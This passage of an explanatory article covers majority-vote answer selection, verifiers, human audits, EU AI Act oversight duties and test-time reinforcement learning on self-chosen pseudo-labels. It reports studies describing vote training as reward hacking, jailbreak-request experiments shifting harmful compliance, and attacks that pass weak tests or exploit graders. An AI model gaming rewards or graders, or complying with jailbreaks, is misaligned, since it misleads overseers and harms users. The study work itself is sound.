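1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − pc). The table uses the catch rates from the two experiments.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Reviews if 1% of outputs are wrong | Reviews if 0.1% are wrong |
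|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 82% | 364 | 3,652 |
| 44% | 680 | 6,807 |
| 31% | 965 | 9,663 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many outputs the system produces, as long as the audit covers only a small fraction of them. A service with ten million outputs a month needs no more reviews than one with 100,000.

A clean audit is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss errors. If they catch only 44% of errors, finding none in 300 randomly chosen outputs gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2.3%, compared with about 1% if they caught every error.

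False alarms add to the work of human review. In an audit of 680 outputs with a 1% error rate, reviewers who catch 44% of errors will find about three. If they also object to 10% of correct outputs, as the experts in Dong and colleagues' study did, they will raise about 67 false alarms. Someone then has to check about 70 objections to confirm three errors.

A purely random audit can also miss a fault that affects only one kind of request. Suppose one request in 10,000 involves a particular tax rule, and the model always gets that rule wrong. An audit of 299 random outputs has only a 3% chance of including such a request. An auditor who chose to check one would find the fault, provided they recognized the error. An audit should therefore include some outputs from each important kind of request as well as a random sample of all outputs.

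To use the table, an operator needs the reviewers' catch rate. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which organizations test whether staff depend too much on AI. One way to run a drill is to add known errors to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 22 out of 50, the estimate is 44%, with a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 58%. The planted errors should resemble the ones the model actually makes, because a drill full of easy errors, such as swapped digits, would overstate the catch rate. Bengio and colleagues caution that the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on the task, the people and the setting.

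### From one error to its cause

An error caught in review may be a one-time slip, or it may come from a fault that affects thousands of outputs. If all five stored samples ended in 26, the model probably repeats the error on that question, but the samples don't show whether it makes the same mistake on others.

Two errors with the same cause are better evidence than one, but finding them takes more reviews. If a single cause makes 1% of outputs wrong, perfect reviewers must check 473 outputs for a 95% chance of catching at least two of its errors. Reviewers who catch 44% of errors must check about 1,080. If the cause accounts for only a fifth of those wrong outputs, the figures rise to about 2,370 and 5,390.

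Auditors can learn more from the few errors they find by grouping them by cause. Suppose reviewers catch three errors, in an answer about egg sales, a staff timetable and a hotel bill. The errors look unrelated when sorted by topic, but if the reviewers also record what went wrong, they may find that the model skipped the second of two deductions each time. The auditor can then stop relying on random sampling and write new requests that involve two deductions. If the model skips one of them in 80% of such requests, three tests have a 99% chance of exposing the fault.

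The cause of an error also determines how to fix it. In Maiorano's study, the gate had failed 16 cases for slow responses and four for faults in routing or measurement. Faster servers might have fixed many of the slow responses, but they wouldn't have stopped the assistant from inventing product features. Reviewers often disagree about whether an output is wrong, so they will probably also disagree about the cause. Two people should therefore label at least some of the errors independently.

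### What people add besides accuracy

These studies give little reason to think that people reliably detect errors. The case for involving them rests partly on what they can do that a vote or a score can't.

People can question the criterion itself. Maiorano's gate failed 16 responses for taking longer than 15 seconds, but the judge model found nothing wrong with the text of nine of them. Unlike the program that applies the limit, a person can consider whether a good answer should fail for being late, and may decide to raise the limit for difficult questions. A reviewer of the duck-egg problem could ask whether the customer wants to know the woman's income before or after the cost of feed.

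A person can also answer for a decision by explaining it to the customer, defending it to a regulator and accepting the consequences. Bengio and colleagues list greater human accountability among the proposed remedies for automation bias. But accountability gives little protection if the reviewer has no time to check the output or no power to reject it. In that case, the reviewer takes the blame for a decision the software effectively made.

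Finally, a person can stop the system. Under full approval, rejecting an output prevents only one error. If the error keeps recurring, someone may need to withdraw a feature or switch the whole system off until it is repaired. An audit that finds such an error does little good unless someone has the authority to act on it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect faults and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to intervene or stop the system safely.

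Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest standard, since the experts in Dong and colleagues' study knew the AI could be wrong and still missed most of the planted errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes an earlier warning from the European Parliament that human correction of AI is "not feasible in all cases".

The article does not require a person to approve every output, and it sets no audit size or minimum catch rate. It only requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A review queue of only split votes would seem to fall short, because the overseers could not detect faults that all the samples share, but the article doesn't address this case. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, where two competent people must separately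 confirm an identification before the organization acts on it. There are possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on how it selects its outputs. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas the law covers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. Either system could select its outputs by majority vote, but the oversight duties would normally apply only to the second.

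Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the start because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

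## When the model is trained on the answers it selected

When a system only selects outputs, its model does not change, so a wrong vote spoils only one answer. Test-time reinforcement learning uses the vote to retrain the model on the questions it is answering, so a wrong vote can also change later answers. The method needs no answer key, which makes it attractive in fields without labelled data.

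### How the training loop works

Each round has four steps:

1. The model draws several samples for each question in a batch, often 64 per question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes a majority vote. The winner becomes the pseudo-label, an answer the model chose itself, which the training treats as correct.
3. Each sample that ends in the pseudo-label earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
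4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded samples more likely and the others less likely.

The next round draws its samples from the updated model, and the same questions usually come up again many times.

A single sample from the retrained model can sometimes be at least as accurate as a vote over many samples from the original model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on the MATH-500 questions without their answers raised its single-sample accuracy from 32.7% to 73.0%. A vote over 16 samples without retraining scored 65.0%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the retrained model scored 15.8%, compared with 19.2% for the vote.

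### One round with a wrong majority

Suppose the duck-egg model answers 26 with probability 60% and the correct 18 with probability 40%. In ten typical samples, six end in 26 and earn the reward. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. If a share f of the samples match the pseudo-label, each of them gets a push of

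√((1 − f)/f)

and each of the others gets −√(f/(1 − f)). With f = 0.6, the pushes are +0.82 for each wrong sample and −1.22 for each correct one.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how far one round could move the model. If the majority answer has a share p, its new share is at most

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, the shares develop like this:

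| Round | 26 (wrong) | 18 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 3.2% |

These are upper limits because the formula assumes the model adapts fully to each set of rewards. Real training makes one small adjustment to the model before the next vote. With β = 10, the share could reach at most 62.4% after the first round, but ten such rounds could raise it to 80.3%.

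The formula doesn't use the content of the egg problem, so the probability of 18 would have grown just as fast if it had started at 60%. This is why the method can improve a model whose most likely answers are mostly right.

The chance of escaping a wrong majority shrinks quickly. In a vote over 64 samples, the correct answer, 18, would win by luck about 5% of the time at the start, and almost never once 80% of samples gave the wrong answer, 26. When every sample gives 26, they all earn the average reward, so training on that question no longer changes the model. Only training on other questions could then correct the error.

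He and colleagues also state a theorem that the initial majority answer's share converges to 100% if the same answer keeps winning and its share rises every round. Those two assumptions don't guarantee convergence to 100%, since the share could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off at 70%. The experiments support near-unanimity better than the theorem does.

### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

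In the clearest example, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 (*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*). Average agreement rose to nearly 100%, but almost all the pseudo-labels remained wrong and accuracy fell to zero.

The model's accuracy started at 0.8%, so it could not fall much. Training did more damage to agreement as a warning signal. Before training, many of the wrong answers could have been flagged for review because their agreement was low, but afterwards nearly all of them would have passed any reasonable threshold.

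This outcome was not typical. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested five small models on six question sets. Across the 30 combinations, plain vote training raised final accuracy in 23, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. In one of the four declines, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on about 1,350 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. A moderate starting accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a severe decline. As with voting alone, taking more samples doesn't help when the most likely answer is wrong.

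Agreement also rises when a model trains on true answers, so the speed of the rise matters. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 with either vote rewards or true labels. Agreement rose much faster with vote rewards. Accuracy stopped improving soon after agreement reached its ceiling, at around update 125. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% with vote rewards and to 62.7% with true labels.

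That 40-point gap overstates how much worse it is to train on votes than on true labels, because Yang and colleagues trained and tested on the same 30 problems. A model trained on the true answers can memorize some of them. The gap also depends on the model. For Qwen3-8B it was 1.1 points, with 33.0% from votes and 34.1% from true labels.

Yang and colleagues call the rapid rise in agreement a form of reward hacking, because the model can earn more reward by agreeing with itself, whether or not its answers are right. Voting avoids this problem only when it is used to select outputs and not to train the model.

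Vote training can also leave fewer problems with a correct answer among the model's samples, which limits what a verifier could recover later. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 and tested it on AMC, another set of competition problems. Single-sample accuracy rose from 23.2% to 27.3%, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 16 samples fell from 67.5% to 54.2%. On two other sets, that share fell by less than two percentage points.

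### Refusals and harmful answers

People also send requests that a model should refuse, and a training loop that takes in all requests will include those in the voting. In March 2026, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues tested this in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They mixed 60 harmful requests with every 100 AMC problems and trained five small models on the votes. A separate safety model judged how often each model complied with harmful requests kept out of the training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which solved 24.0% of the AMC problems before training.

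| Harmful requests in the mix | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after | AMC accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 37.7% |
| JailbreakV-28k | 22% | 10% | 35.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 36% | 2% | 32.3% |
| Llama Artifacts | 82% | 94% | 36.0% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training strengthens whichever response was already dominant. Before training, this model mostly refused the first two sets and mostly complied with the third, and training increased both tendencies. It also improved less at mathematics in all three cases.

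Results for the other models complicate that conclusion. Across five models and three sets of requests, harmful compliance rose in only one of the 15 combinations and fell in 13. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct lost its dominant response, complying with 74% of the Llama Artifacts requests before training and none afterwards.

Khattar and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The software took the last token of each reply as its "answer". Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful replies end in many different ways, so refusals could win the vote even when most replies were harmful. If so, the training strengthens the most common ending, even if only a minority of replies share it. Changing the extraction rule might change the result.

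A fall in harmful compliance doesn't prove that the model has learned to refuse sensibly, because a model that gives the same useless reply to everything would also score well on a test that counts only harmful replies. With the Llama Artifacts requests included, Llama 3 8B fell from 6.5% to 0% on AMC. The smallest Llama model often produced stock sentences such as "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0".

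Harmless data had the opposite effect. When Khattar and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with 50 ordinary instructions, compliance with the JailbreakV-28k requests rose in all five models. It rose from 9% to 22% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 4% to 20% in Llama 3.2 3B. The smallest increase, from 1% to 3%, could be noise. Training on mathematics alone had left these rates almost unchanged. Compliance probably rose because the votes rewarded following instructions, and the models then followed harmful ones too.

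A simple safeguard is to give a reward only when the winning answer is a number. In a test with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, this prevented both the change in refusals and the decline in mathematics performance, but it failed against requests designed to get around it.

### When training on votes helps

The most detailed evidence in favour of the method comes from He and colleagues, some of whom helped introduce it in 2025. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three other sets. At first, vote rewards worked as well as true labels, and sometimes better. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried different settings and five kinds of internal reward, and nearly every run eventually declined. The most stable configuration lasted about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

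The kind of reward affected how the model failed. Performance declined most slowly when the reward was based on votes or self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition.

Accuracy remained stable through 600 updates when the model trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems using three random seeds and got the same result each time. They suggest that a small set teaches the model a few specific answers without changing its general behaviour. In support of this, the model moved about half as far from its original version with 32 problems as with 512.

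Training on wrong majority answers can still improve accuracy on other problems. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its original majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 updates, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had risen. The training seems to make the model favour its most likely answers in general, which helps whenever those answers are correct.

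A smaller study gives weaker support for the same conclusion. He and colleagues trained the model on single problems, using its confidence as the reward. On 22 of 25 problems, the model grew more confident without changing whether its answer was right. They then trained it on six problems with mostly wrong rewards, and this corrected its answers to two problems outside that set. But in the first experiment, training directly on those two problems had already corrected the model's answers, so they were unusually favourable test cases.

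Scattered errors also make a wrong vote less harmful. *CoRE*, by Mehrish and Vascon (2026), explains that when the pseudo-label is wrong, wrong samples that disagree with it still correctly receive no reward. Suppose the correct answer is 18, and of ten samples, three end in 26, two end in 18, and the other five end in five different wrong answers. The vote picks 26, but half of the rewards are still right because the five scattered errors receive 0. If six samples end in 26 and four in 18, every reward is wrong.

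A small set of problems does not by itself make training safe, since Wang, Wang and colleagues saw a collapse with only 30. Their result is compatible with that of He and colleagues because the two studies measured accuracy on different problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the model on the problems that had received wrong votes. He and colleagues found gains on other problems, while the model kept choosing wrong answers to the ones it trained on.

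The model matters too. In He and colleagues' tests on the large problem set, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed within 40 updates, while more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout for a Qwen model already trained on worked solutions. The favourable results come from short runs or small sets of mathematics problems, and from models whose most likely answers are often right on the questions that matter. All the experiments used small open-weight models, so the limits for larger ones are unknown.

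### Repairs that use only the model's own signals

Several teams have tried to fix the loop without adding outside information, and they treat strong agreement in opposite ways. Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions with very few distinct answers, because strong agreement may be a sign of reward hacking. Wang, Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates when agreement is weak, because another draw might change the selected answer. Both concerns are reasonable, but the samples don't show which one applies to a given question.

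Yan and colleagues give the positive reward only if the top answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 points. They also penalize answers that are both rare and uncertain. In the duck-egg example, 26 has 60% of the votes and leads by 20 points, so it would still earn the reward. Yang and colleagues' penalty might slow the growth of 26 but can't reverse it.

Mehrish and Vascon's method can overturn a majority. It links samples that give the same answer, with stronger links for similar reasoning and higher confidence, and looks for the group whose members support one another most. Without the confidence signal, a correct group of n samples beats a wrong group of m only if its links are more than

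(m − 1)/(n − 1)

times as strong. For four samples ending in 18 against six ending in 26, that ratio is 1.67. With Mehrish and Vascon's settings, similar reasoning alone can make one group's links at most about 1.8 times as strong as another's, so a smaller minority also needs higher confidence. If the wrong samples are the more confident ones, the method has little chance of correcting the vote, and if all the samples agree, it has nothing to choose between.

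The average gains are mostly small. Across 42 combinations of model and test, Mehrish and Vascon's method improved on the untrained models by 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for plain vote training. Yang and colleagues' full method beat plain vote training by between 0.5 and 4.3 points, depending on the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 settings, but that count includes two settings in which every method collapsed, one of which is the AIME 2025 example.

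In some settings, though, an internal repair prevented serious damage. Plain vote training left Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 10.9% on the MMLU-Pro questions, while Wang, Wang and colleagues' method reached 45.3%. When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, plain vote training peaked at 14.5% and then deteriorated, while their method reached 41.6%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, their method reached only 29.5%, against 31.6% for plain vote training. They think the smaller model's answers were so scattered that the training rarely gave a positive reward.

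### Repairs that add an outside tool

Liao and colleagues bring in outside information by running code. A separate coding model turns each sample's reasoning into a short program, an interpreter runs it, and the sample passes if the program's output matches the sample's answer. In their best setting, a sample that passes counts as five votes.

Suppose three of the four samples ending in 18 pass, and one of the six ending in 26 does. Then 18 gets 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 votes and 26 gets 5 + 5 = 10, so the next update favours 18, the correct answer. But a program that copies the sample's misreading of the problem would still confirm 26.

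On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% when trained with this method, compared with 15.8% with plain vote training. It scored 18.3% when the separate model checked the samples without running any code, and 16.7% when it acted as its own verifier during training. Two other models did almost as well with themselves as verifier as with the separate one, so the benefit of a second model varies.

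Only about 73% of the checks' verdicts were right, and discarding every sample that failed was less reliable than giving extra votes to those that passed. With a very weak coding model, the pseudo-labels were less stable than those from a plain vote. The tool also has to be kept out of writing the answers it checks. Accuracy fell when Liao and colleagues kept the plain vote but let the model under training run code while writing its answers.

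Checking can reduce the total number of tokens used in training. With 16 samples per question, the checked version reached 20.0% and used 60% fewer tokens than plain vote training with 64 samples.

An external checker helps more on logic puzzles. The characters in each puzzle either always tell the truth or always lie, and a logic solver can check a solution exactly. Training on answers chosen by vote lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the solver raised it to 78.5%.

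He and colleagues also report steady improvement when a model checks its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles. They class this as an external reward because checking a sum is easier than finding one, although the model itself does the checking. The base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

Results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024 allow a rough comparison of the repairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version.

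| Repair | Extra information | Plain vote training | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Confidence and variety of answers | 14.1% | 14.6% |
| Mehrish and Vascon | Confidence and similarity of reasoning | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Strength of agreement, probabilities and stored earlier answers | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Liao and colleagues | Results of running code | 15.8% | 20.8% |

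The tool brought the largest gain, but only by a small margin. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the plain method's scores differ by almost six points between studies. The stronger argument for a tool is that it can contradict a unanimous vote. But in Liao and colleagues' method, the tool can only shift votes between answers the model has already given, so an operator would also need a rule that withholds the reward when every sample fails.

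### What to watch during training

The most important measure is accuracy on labelled questions kept out of training. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance when a decline will begin, so the operator should test regularly and keep earlier versions of the model to return to. With 300 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, so a small test set will miss a slow decline.

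The operator should also label some of the questions in the training stream. In He and colleagues' experiment with wrong votes, the model improved on tests of other problems while settling on wrong answers to the problems it trained on.

He et al. propose counting the training updates until fewer than 1% of the rewards are right, as a quick way to predict how much a model would gain from training on true labels. Checking whether a reward is right requires true labels, although they describe the method as needing none, so it can't serve as an alarm in a system without them.

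The operator should record the majority's share for every question in every round. A rising share is normal in successful training, but if it keeps rising while accuracy on the held-out labelled tests is flat or falling, the operator should stop the training. Once a question's share reaches 100%, a person or a tool should check the answer, because voting can no longer correct it.

The operator should test refusals separately at each checkpoint, using fixed sets of harmful and ordinary requests. Harmful replies, refusals of ordinary requests and unusable replies should each be counted separately, since a broken model whose replies are unusable would look safe on a single harmfulness score. A change in the mix of incoming requests is a reason to run this test early, even if all the new requests are harmless.

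## The three pipelines compared on one workload

This comparison uses the same invented workload of 10,000 questions for all three pipelines. A majority vote gets 9,000 of them right. On the other 1,000, every sample gives the same wrong answer. Real systems also make errors on which the samples disagree, but the workload leaves these out because an agreement threshold can catch many of them.

### Adding a verifier

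Self-selection delivers all 1,000 wrong answers and flags none of them, because each has 100% agreement.

Adding a verifier lets the system reject 60% of the wrong answers. The system replaces 43% of these rejected answers with right ones and withholds the rest. The verifier's mistakes also lead the system to replace 1% of the right answers with wrong ones.

- Of the 1,000 wrong answers, 400 get through, 258 become right and 342 never reach the user.
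- Of the 9,000 right answers, 90 become wrong.

Users receive 9,168 right answers and 490 wrong ones, and 342 questions go unanswered.

The 43% is the share of wrong votes for which Ma and Zhang found a right answer among the samples. It is generous for this workload, because when a wrong vote is unanimous, none of the samples is right and any replacement has to come from a new attempt. Ma and Zhang's executed programs corrected about 13% of the wrong votes at best. If the system could replace only 13% of the rejected answers, it would deliver 8,988 right answers, slightly fewer than the vote alone, but still only 490 wrong ones.

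Two common designs would lose the benefit entirely. One runs the verifier only when the samples disagree, so it would check none of the 1,000 errors. Agrawal and colleagues used such a gate to save money, and on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam problems, 46.2% of the unanimous answers it let through were wrong. The other design counts the verifier's answer as one vote among several. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) tested this with seven votes. Replacing one vote can't overturn a lead of three or more, so the gain at those leads was zero, although a strong verifier added 15 points when the lead was smaller. To catch unanimous errors, a verifier has to check unanimous answers and be able to veto them.

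The verifier may also share some of the model's misconceptions. If it accepts 500 of the 1,000 wrong answers for that reason and rejects 60% of the other 500, it rejects only 300 in total. The system then delivers 9,039 right answers and 790 wrong ones, and withholds 171.

Half is a guess, but some overlap is likely if the two models are related. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. Verification helped most when the verifier came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

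### Adding people

A random audit of 300 outputs from self-selection would include about 30 wrong answers. If reviewers catch 44% of errors, as the experts rating teaching videos did, they will find about 13. At five minutes per output, the audit takes 25 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 outputs would take 833 hours and catch 440 errors, leaving 560, more than the 490 that remain with the verifier.

The audit catches 13 of the 1,000 errors, which achieves little if the only aim is to fix those 13 answers. It is much more useful if the errors have a few common causes. If ten faults each cause 100 errors, the audit has a 73% chance of catching at least one error from any given fault, so it would expose about seven of the ten. Repairing those seven would prevent about 700 errors in the next 10,000 questions, provided that one example is enough to diagnose a fault and the repair works fully. If the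 errors came from 1,000 unrelated faults, repairing the ones the audit found would prevent about 13.

### Bias, cost and detectability

The table shows compute relative to the amount used to generate the samples. The verifier figures come from Montgomery and colleagues, who scored or checked all 32 samples per question.

| Pipeline | Bias | Computing | Reviewers' time | Repeated errors flagged before use |
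|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Favours the model's most common answer | 1.00 | None | 0 of 1,000 |
| With a scoring model | Favours answers like those marked right in its training | 1.02 | None | 600, or 300 if it shares half the errors |
| With one written check per sample | Favours arguments the checker finds convincing | About 2.55 | None | 600 or 300, by the same assumption |
| With an audit of 300 | Misses errors that look plausible to reviewers | 1.00 | 25 hours | About 13 |
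| With review of every output | Misses errors that look plausible to reviewers | 1.00 | 833 hours | 440 |

The table assumes that both verifiers are equally accurate, so the scoring model looks like the obvious choice. Written checks would have to catch more errors to justify the extra compute. But a builder doesn't have to check every sample. When all 32 agree, one written check of one sample may be enough, and would raise total compute only to about 1.05.

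### Which assumptions decide the ranking

Each row of this table changes one assumption in the verifier calculation.

| Case | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Verifier, original assumptions | 9,168 | 490 | 342 |
| It shares half the model's errors | 9,039 | 790 | 171 |
| The system can replace only 13% of rejected wrong answers | 8,988 | 490 | 522 |
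| It spoils 5% of right answers | 8,808 | 850 | 342 |
| It rejects only 17% of wrong answers | 8,983 | 920 | 97 |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, includes a real case like the one in the last row. The share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model generating the answers got stronger. An operator who upgrades the model and keeps the old verifier could therefore lose most of the protection without noticing.

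The verifier delivers fewer wrong answers than self-selection in all five rows, but it also delivers fewer right answers in three of them. Which pipeline ranks higher depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

The number of right answers the verifier spoils matters a great deal because there are so many of them. If e is the model's error rate, t the share of wrong answers the verifier rejects and r the share of right answers it spoils, the share of wrong answers delivered is

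e(1 − t) + (1 − e)r

This is an improvement on e only if

t/r > (1 − e)/e

A verifier that reduces one model's errors can increase those of a more accurate model. With an error rate of 10%, t must be more than nine times r for the verifier to help. The invented verifier's t is 60 times its r, well above that threshold. With an error rate of 1%, t would have to be more than 99 times r, and the same verifier would raise the number of errors from 100 to 139.

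Agrawal and colleagues derived a similar condition for overturning a vote. They also found that a model checking its own answers was only 1.3 to 1.6 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one, while the stronger checker was between 12 and 49 times as likely.

The harm comes from replacing right answers, so the system could instead withhold rejected answers or send them to a person. This matters most when the verifier is inaccurate. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, replacing the rejected right answers with wrong ones would bring the workload's total to 1,794 errors. Withholding rejected answers would leave 336 errors and 1,836 unanswered questions.

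### A procedure for choosing

If a program can execute or prove the answer, that check is a better first choice than another language model because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment of what looks right. The remaining risk is that the program checks the wrong thing.

The next step is to estimate how much time a repeated error wastes across every user who will receive it. In the workload, a five-minute review prevents an error with probability 0.10 × 0.44, or 4.4%. Reviewing every output therefore saves time only if an error wastes more than about 1.9 hours. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) ran a similar calculation with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the prompt, a lookup took three minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so checking everything saved time above an error rate of 4.5%. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched near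 the break-even rate. An operator who tells an AI reviewer that errors are rare may therefore get no checking.

Measuring t and r requires a labelled set of questions like the live ones, so the next step is to check whether one exists. Even a fairly large set leaves r uncertain. If the verifier rejects three of 300 right answers, the 95% interval for r runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%. At 2.9%, the verifier in the workload would deliver no more right answers than the vote alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to check for errors that judges share. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

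The test should draw many samples per question. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, looked for unsafe replies from a small Qwen model. Of the prompts with no failure in five samples, 16% produced at least one in a separate run of 150. The overall failure rate hardly changed, so five samples measured the average well but missed many of the prompts that could fail. The researchers then used the five-sample results to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail, and 41% of those in the top tenth by predicted risk did. In addition to checking the random sample, an auditor with little time could prioritize requests that resemble known failures.

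Outputs used in training should meet a higher standard, because the model can learn its own repeated errors. In this workload, 10% of the answers chosen by vote would be wrong labels, compared with 5.1% of the answers delivered with the verifier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, getting outside labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose the problems at random.

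The last step is to name the person who will read the log. The verifier in this workload rejects 690 answers, including 90 correct ones. Reviewing them all takes 57.5 hours, and auditing 300 accepted answers adds 25 hours. If nobody has that time, the system should return "no answer" to users instead of putting their questions in a queue that nobody reads.

### A mathematics tutor

A program can check most final answers in school mathematics, and a proof checker can check formal proofs. *LeanTutor* (2026) describes a tutor that uses a language model for conversation and a theorem prover for reasoning. If a tutor has a fixed question bank, people can also check each question once. If the 10,000 requests came from 500 questions, checking the answers to all 500 would take about 42 hours and cover every repeat.

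Checking final answers leaves the explanations unchecked. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found that the model made the same mistake in 30 pieces of feedback on a statistics exam, misreading a regression variable for the number of children in a household. Students can also reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) found that even the best model tested raised about four false alarms for each real misconception it detected in such work. But 71% of the missed cases came from two types of question, so a teacher could review those closely.

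Full approval may not be worth the reviewers' time if the only goal is correctness. In the trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025), expert tutors reviewed every message before a student saw it. They approved 76.4% with changes of at most one or two characters, and a later review found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Most of the tutors' edits concerned pacing or tone. The error count may be too low because it includes only errors the tutors recognized. The model also had outside help, because its prompt explained the misconception behind each student's wrong answer.

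A sensible design for a tutor therefore includes an executed check on every answer and a random audit of explanations, with the errors grouped by question. Any conversation used for training should pass both the answer check and a review of its explanation.

### A code assistant

Code can be run, so a code assistant should have tests and a registry lookup for package names. Running a large test suite on every sample can be expensive. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, reduce the cost by scoring samples with a cheap reward model and testing the highest scorers first. If no sample passes, the software draws more. The total cost is

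(cost of generating and scoring a sample) × (samples) + (cost of a test run) × (test runs)

On programming problems, this cost 5.5 times less than the cheapest fixed plan that also solved every problem. But Dughmi and colleagues included only problems for which at least one sample was right. If the model always gets a problem wrong, the search never ends, so the builder needs to set a limit at which the software stops and returns nothing.

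Passing the tests doesn't prove that code is right. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attack found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests. It deliberately searched for weak tests, so ordinary errors should pass less often. Having a language model write the tests is risky too. In the same study, 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference fix.

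A repeated error can be very harmful here, because one insecure pattern may enter thousands of programs. People should write or review the tests for security and other critical functions, and audit some of the code that passes. If the results are also used for training, the model must not be able to change the tests. In one set of tool-use tasks that Gupta and Joshi cite, making the graders harder to exploit cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing legitimate success.

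### A summarizer of medical records

A medical summary can't be tested by running it, and its most important error may be an omission. If most samples omit a patient's allergy, the most typical one probably will too.

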